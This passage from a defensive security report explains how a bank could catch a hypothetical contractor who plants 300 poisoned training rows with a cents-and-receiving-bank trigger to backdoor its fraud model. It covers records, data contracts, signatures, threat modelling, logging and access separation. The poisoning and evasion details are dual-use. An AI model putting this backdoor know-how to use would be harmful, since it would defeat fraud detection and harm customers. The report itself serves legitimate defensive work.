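The second and third entries contradict each other, since 300 rows come from a source that is not allowed to add any. A model team that knew nothing about backdoors could still notice this and ask about it. But the contradiction appears only if the row count is correct. A data team that relied on memory would probably write that all 500,000 rows came from the payment system, and the model team would then trust the table more than it did without a record. Appel warns that the people who fill in a security section may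 lack the necessary information and produce false documentation. It would be safer for the database to count the rows added by each account.

Many teams don't write such records. Appel cites a study of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the models had a card. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases, so fewer than one model in ten came with a description of its risks. Developers in the study were encouraged but not required to write cards. A company that required records could do better, though some might be written in a hurry. In a 2020 survey of 146 software practitioners, which Appel also cites, errors and gaps in documentation were common, and lack of time was the main reason.

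Nobody has yet measured whether Appel's additions make models safer. She suggests that an organisation require them for some of its staff, attack both the documented and the undocumented systems, and compare how often the attacks succeed.

### Data agreements with automatic checks

A record describes a table after someone has made it. A data agreement, which engineers often call a data contract, sets out in advance what the table must contain, and a program checks each new version. The bank's agreement could have four rules:

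1. Every row has a positive amount, a valid account number, a time and a label.
2. Every transfer appears once in the payment logs, with the same amount and receiving account.
3. Every reported fraud that now has the label "legitimate" has the number of a closed investigation.
4. Only the payment system has added rows.

The contractor's rows would pass the first rule but fail the second and fourth. The third rule is meant to stop a more careful contractor who relabels real frauds instead of inventing transfers. To get past it, that contractor would also need a false entry in the investigators' files.

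Rules like these produce false alarms. If delays kept 0.5% of genuine transfers out of the payment logs, about 2,500 genuine rows would fail the second rule along with the 300 false ones. A busy data team might then turn the rule off. Sorting the failures by source would separate the two groups, because the delays would affect only rows from the payment system. The agreement should also require each team to announce changes to its data, since unannounced changes would cause false alarms too.

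### Signatures and bills of materials

The program that checks the agreement must verify that nobody has altered the table since the last check. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and New Zealand, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures for this. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A signature ties that code to the holder of a secret key.

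The agencies recommend a signed record of provenance that lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever changes the data signs the change. The organisation checks the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database.

This check would have stopped the training if the contractor had secretly edited the stored table. But the contractor had permission to add rows and would have signed them with a valid key, so the check would have passed. A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that the data have not changed since, but not that a transfer took place, that its label is correct, or that the signer was supposed to add it. The agencies similarly note that signed information about the origin of images and other media does not by itself establish whether the content is true.

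The signatures would still help after the thefts. The bank could list every row the contractor had signed, and the contractor would find it hard to blame a colleague.

Hashes also catch only some attacks on web data. An attacker can replace files in a published list of web sources by buying expired web addresses, and the agencies say that enough addresses for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. If the publisher stored a hash of each original file, anyone who downloaded a replacement would notice the difference. Hashes would not help with Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times, because an attacker could insert false text just before a copy was made and the hash would match the false text. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

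A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. For the bank's model, it would name the version of the training table, the training code, the software libraries and any model the bank had started from, each with its hash. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes one framework that generates such a list for software while preparing a model for release. The bank could have used these lists to find which other models had used the poisoned table, though they would not have exposed the backdoor itself, because the table would have appeared as an approved part. Without the lists, managers might leave a second backdoored model running or switch off every model they have. Japan AISI, the Japanese AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may shut down more than they need to.

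Signing the finished model also helps the model and deployment teams notice when it has changed. If the deployment team compresses the model, the new file has a different hash and no longer matches the old signature, which could prompt someone to repeat the tests against evasion attacks. The signature doesn't show whether the original model has a backdoor, because it would be valid either way.

The agencies give no figures for how much tampering these measures prevent.

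### A joint threat modelling session

Teams can use records and signatures to answer questions they have already thought of, and threat modelling to find the ones they have missed. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, with what access, by what route and for what purpose. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to map their data flows from end to end and record where an attack would look like normal behaviour. He also advises them to decide beforehand what they can isolate without stopping the service.

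At the bank, one person from each of the four teams could do this in about two hours. In this invented session, the contractor's 300 rows are already in the table:

1. **Draw the route.** The data team draws the path from the payment system through labelling to the training table. The model team adds training and testing, and the deployment team adds live payments. The deployment team also draws an arrow back to the start, because investigators' decisions about held transfers become labels for the next version.
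2. **Ask who can change what.** The data team explains that the contractor only sets labels. The security team looks up the permissions and finds that the contractor's account can also add rows.
3. **Compare assumptions.** The model team assumes that an investigator has examined every transfer. The data team corrects this, since investigators see only the transfers that the system has flagged.
4. **Choose an attacker.** The group considers a labeller who wants stolen money to pass. The model team explains that a few hundred false labels with a shared trigger might be enough. The deployment team lists the fields that a customer can choose, which are the likeliest triggers.
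5. **Ask what each team would notice.** The data team would see plausible rows, the model team a normal test score and the deployment team no extra alarms. The group concludes that nobody would notice.
6. **Agree on checks.** The security team removes the permission that afternoon. The data team compares the table with the payment logs and finds the 300 rows. The model team will change the cents and the receiving bank in known frauds and see whether the scores drop.
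7. **Plan for a failure.** The deployment team suggests going back to the previous model if this one proves unsafe. The data team points out that the previous model may have used the same rows. They agree to hold all suspicious transfers to a particular bank by a simple rule until a clean model is ready.

The most useful discovery comes in the second step and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The data team knew what the contractor was supposed to do, and the security team could find out what the contractor was able to do. Neither team had a reason to compare the two before the meeting.

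The fourth step does require someone who knows about attacks on models. Without that person, the group might list stolen passwords and stop there, as many of the practitioners interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues probably would have. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends going through MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and matching its attack techniques to the parts of the system (*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, 2025). Doing this would at least lead the group to consider poisoning.

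The second step can catch misunderstandings like a recent one between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of a security company, describes how the misunderstanding affected tests of Anthropic's AI agents. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines had access to the live internet. No attacker was involved. If the two organisations had drawn the connections together and checked each one, they would probably have found the mistake.

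### Logs that the security team can read

Many security teams monitor their organisation with a security information and event management system (SIEM), software that collects logs from many sources and looks for connections between them. Models often aren't connected to it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends connecting them and lists the information to record, including the time, the user, the input, the output, the model's version, its confidence and a session number. It also advises tracking which user inputs later become training data. The bank would need that record to trace a thief who was poisoning the model through ordinary payments.

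Logs would not have revealed the backdoor before the first theft, but they could have shortened the time between the first thefts and the discovery of the trigger. Suppose that customers report 40 thefts that the model missed, and the security team looks for two with the same number of cents and the same receiving bank. Forty thefts form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. If all 100 cent values and 2,000 banks were equally common, a given pair would match on both by chance once in 200,000 times. The chance of finding any match at all would therefore be about

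780 ÷ 200,000 = 0.4%.

Real payments often end in 00 or 99 cents and go to large banks, so innocent matches are more common than this. Two thefts of sums ending in 37 cents that went to the same small bank would still be worth investigating. The security team can investigate them only if the logs contain the amount and the receiving bank, and someone adds the customers' reports to the logs.

People also need to know which changes in the logs are suspicious. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's inputs or results probably reflect drift, the natural change in data over time, while abrupt and dramatic ones probably mean an attack. This is a poor guide for the bank, because the contractor's backdoor changes the overall results too little to fit either description, and a thief's gradual increases in the amounts would look like drift. Drift can also be abrupt,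 as in the agencies' own example of a switch from miles to kilometres. The data team could explain such a jump in one message if it knew that the security team was watching.

Official guidance on these logs is still incomplete. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering new logging advice that would cover model changes, provenance and evidence for investigations. Five national cyber security agencies issued narrower advice in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that they suggested sending data on token use to the SIEM, because a sudden rise may mean that someone is stealing data.

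### Incident plans

An incident plan assigns roles before an attack, while people have time to debate them. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the response team to include machine learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business managers and communications staff. In its example, an engineer takes the model offline, but the incident commander is accountable for the decision. This division of responsibility could have saved the bank some time, since a deployment team that fears blame for stopping payments may wait too long.

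The framework also includes a sample procedure for detecting poisoned training data. A program scans the training file for unusual rows and labels, and a person then reviews the scores and decides whether poisoning is likely. The contractor's rows look ordinary, so the program would probably give them low scores, and the reviewer would have little reason to suspect them. The procedure has no step for checking where the rows came from or asking another team about them, and it ends without alerting anyone. The framework's procedure for hostile instructions to language models, by contrast, sends an alert to the security team. The bank should add steps to the poisoning procedure to compare the rows with the payment logs and to tell the model and deployment teams the result.

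The plan also has to protect the evidence. The Coalition advises investigators to copy the model and other evidence before containing an attack. If the bank's model team immediately retrained the model and overwrote the old one, nobody could later test which trigger it had responded to.

The most recent American guidance is of limited use here. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). It mainly concerns agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so the harm from a backdoor falls outside the main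 definition. Some of the practices would still suit the bank, such as regular drills, a severity scale for incidents and a way for outsiders to report problems, which a customer could use after noticing an odd series of thefts.

### Exercises for attackers and defenders

A plan that nobody has practised may fail for simple reasons, such as an out-of-date phone number. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an imagined attack every quarter with people from different departments. These discussions can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that goes wrong.

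A more demanding exercise is purple teaming, in which a red team of attackers works with a blue team of defenders. At the bank, the red team could add 300 harmless rows with a new trigger to a copy of the training table. The other teams would then spend a week on their normal checks. If they found nothing, the red team would reveal one fact at a time, for example first that the rows came from a single source, then that the trigger involved two fields. The teams would note which fact let them find the rows and who could have supplied it earlier.

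Such an exercise also lets the bank collect its own measurements, such as how long it takes for someone to notice the problem, for that person to tell another team, and for the deployment team to withdraw the model. Repeating the exercise with a different trigger would show whether these times were shorter, although some of any improvement might come from people expecting a test.

Some evidence from ordinary security suggests that poor contact between teams slows defenders down. ExecutiveGov reports that, after simulated attacks on two organisations, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised defenders to break down internal silos that slow detection and response. The sample is small and the attacks were not aimed at machine learning models, but the assessors watched how defenders responded to an attack, which most interviewers do not.

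### The case for separation

Anyone with access to the training data can misuse it or lose a password to someone who will. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n people is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 2.5% for five people and 26% for 60. If the bank opened the training table to all its pipeline teams to improve communication, it might create a larger problem than it solved.

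Knowing the defences can help an attacker as much as having the data. If the contractor learned that the model team varied the cents and the receiving bank in its tests, the next trigger would use the time of day instead. Appel raises the same concern about her own proposal, because a security section in a public model card could help someone plan an attack. Attackers can also use shared working files. *Towards Secure MLOps* mentions malicious scripts hidden in shared notebooks, which are documents that combine notes with runnable code.

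Testers also need some distance from the model team. If the model team knows exactly which altered transfers the testers will use, it can train the model to handle only those, and the test result will be too good. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues warned that testers who spend every day with the model team may also come to share its assumptions. The teams can keep this distance and still communicate. Wu recommends the V-Model, a method from systems engineering that gives each part of a system a clear boundary and pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. The practitioners he interviewed thought it suited their problems with collaboration but would take extra work.

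A shared MLOps platform makes these dangers worse because it puts data, models and deployment behind one set of passwords. *Towards Secure MLOps* warns that a single misconfiguration can expose all of them. It cites the ShadowRay attacks, in which weak authentication let intruders take over computing resources and steal data. An attacker who controlled the whole platform could add rows to the bank's training table, replace the test results and delete the logs.

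Separate systems are not safer in every respect, though. Suppose that a bank has three systems, for data, models and logs, and that an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each:

| | One platform | Three separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls at least one stage | 10% | 27% |
| Attacker controls all three stages | 10% | 0.1% |

Three systems give an attacker more places to try, but make it much harder to both poison the data and hide the evidence. A bank can keep most of the convenience of one platform by storing the logs elsewhere, under the control of people who can't change the data or the models. An attacker would then need to break into two systems to poison the data and hide the evidence.

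### What the SL5 standard restricts

The strictest current proposal for separation comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft is for leading AI companies that want to withstand the world's most capable attackers, including operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Its main restrictions include the following:

- The company's protected network has no connection to outside networks.
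- Systems with direct access to a model's weights (its parameters) sit in separate enclaves, each within a single building.
- Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.
- Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort. Two authorised people must be present there at all times.
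- Critical operations on the protected models need the approval of two people.
- Data from outside wait in a separate area until they have passed a check for hostile content.

These rules would make some defences slower. For example, to run Spectral Signatures, which reads a model's internal values, researchers would have to write the program outside the enclave, get it tested and signed, and then run it inside. If they wanted to try a different test after seeing the first result, they would have to repeat the whole procedure.

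Even with the restrictions, teams also need to know where data came from. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods for detecting hostile content are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Poisoned records could therefore pass the check and enter the network, where people might trust them more because they had passed.

Even this standard requires departments to exchange warnings. Its insider threat programme brings together staff from information security, physical security, personnel security, legal and human resources. According to the NIST text on which the programme builds, some insider crimes follow a period of visible resentment or conflict at work. The labellers described in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, who sabotaged training data because they feared for their jobs, would fit this pattern. A supervisor might have noticed their anger long before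 a data scientist found the bad labels. NIST also warns that using personnel records in this way raises privacy concerns.

The SL5 standard would be excessive for the bank, which is unlikely to face a billion-dollar operation against its fraud model. But the bank could easily adopt two of the standard's ideas, which are to require a second person's approval for new training data and to hold data from contractors in a waiting area.

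### Sharing answers instead of data

Teams can often exchange what they need without giving one another access to raw data or model weights. In most of the bank's examples, one team needs the answer to a specific question:

| Question | What the teams exchange | What stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the training rows real transfers? | The data team sends transfer numbers, and the deployment team returns those it can't find | Customers' names, amounts and accounts |
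| Does one source affect the model strangely? | The data team gives each row a source code, such as A or B | The identity of the labellers |
| Which fields could contain a trigger? | The deployment team sends a list of fields that customers control | Live payments |
| Do the missed frauds have anything in common? | The deployment team sends the shared values and the number of cases | The victims' records |
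| Is this the model that passed the tests? | The model team sends a hash | The model's weights |

The exchange in the first row would have revealed the contractor's 300 transfers while showing the deployment team only a list of numbers. This weakens the argument that better defence requires wider access. Assumptions, origins and alerts matter more than the data themselves for the attacks in the bank's examples.

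However, some checks can't work this way. Whoever runs Spectral Signatures, for instance, needs both the model and the training data. The bank could let the data team run the model team's program and return only the result, but the data team would need the model and would have to trust a program it might not understand.

Answers can also leak private information. Suppose the data team counts rows for anyone who asks. A colleague asks how many payments to a certain clinic are in the table, and the answer is 12. The colleague then asks for the count without one particular customer and gets 11, which reveals that the customer has paid the clinic. Rounding every count to the nearest hundred would prevent this and still show the contractor's 300 rows. But it would also round 40 poisoned rows down to zero, hiding the most careful attackers, who poison only a few rows.

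Alerts pose a similar problem because an insider may receive them. If the data team told everyone who worked on the table that it was examining transfers ending in 37 cents, the contractor would learn of the investigation when the model team did. The bank should therefore send early suspicions to one named person in each team and publish the details later. This precaution will sometimes delay the answer, since the labelling staff could have explained an innocent oddity in a minute.

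The greatest difficulty is that people can share only what they recognise as relevant. The data team did not know that the contractor could add rows, so it could not have told anyone. A list of questions would have helped only if it included one about who could add rows. Restricted exchange works best for problems somebody has already thought of, but people often notice unexpected problems while looking at the same data together. The bank could occasionally allow this, for instance by having two people from different teams examine a small sample of records on a supervised computer.

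Even when a company asks a supplier directly, the answer may be uninformative. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies advise organisations to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for poisoning could truthfully certify this. The bank should also ask what the supplier checked, how, and what it found.
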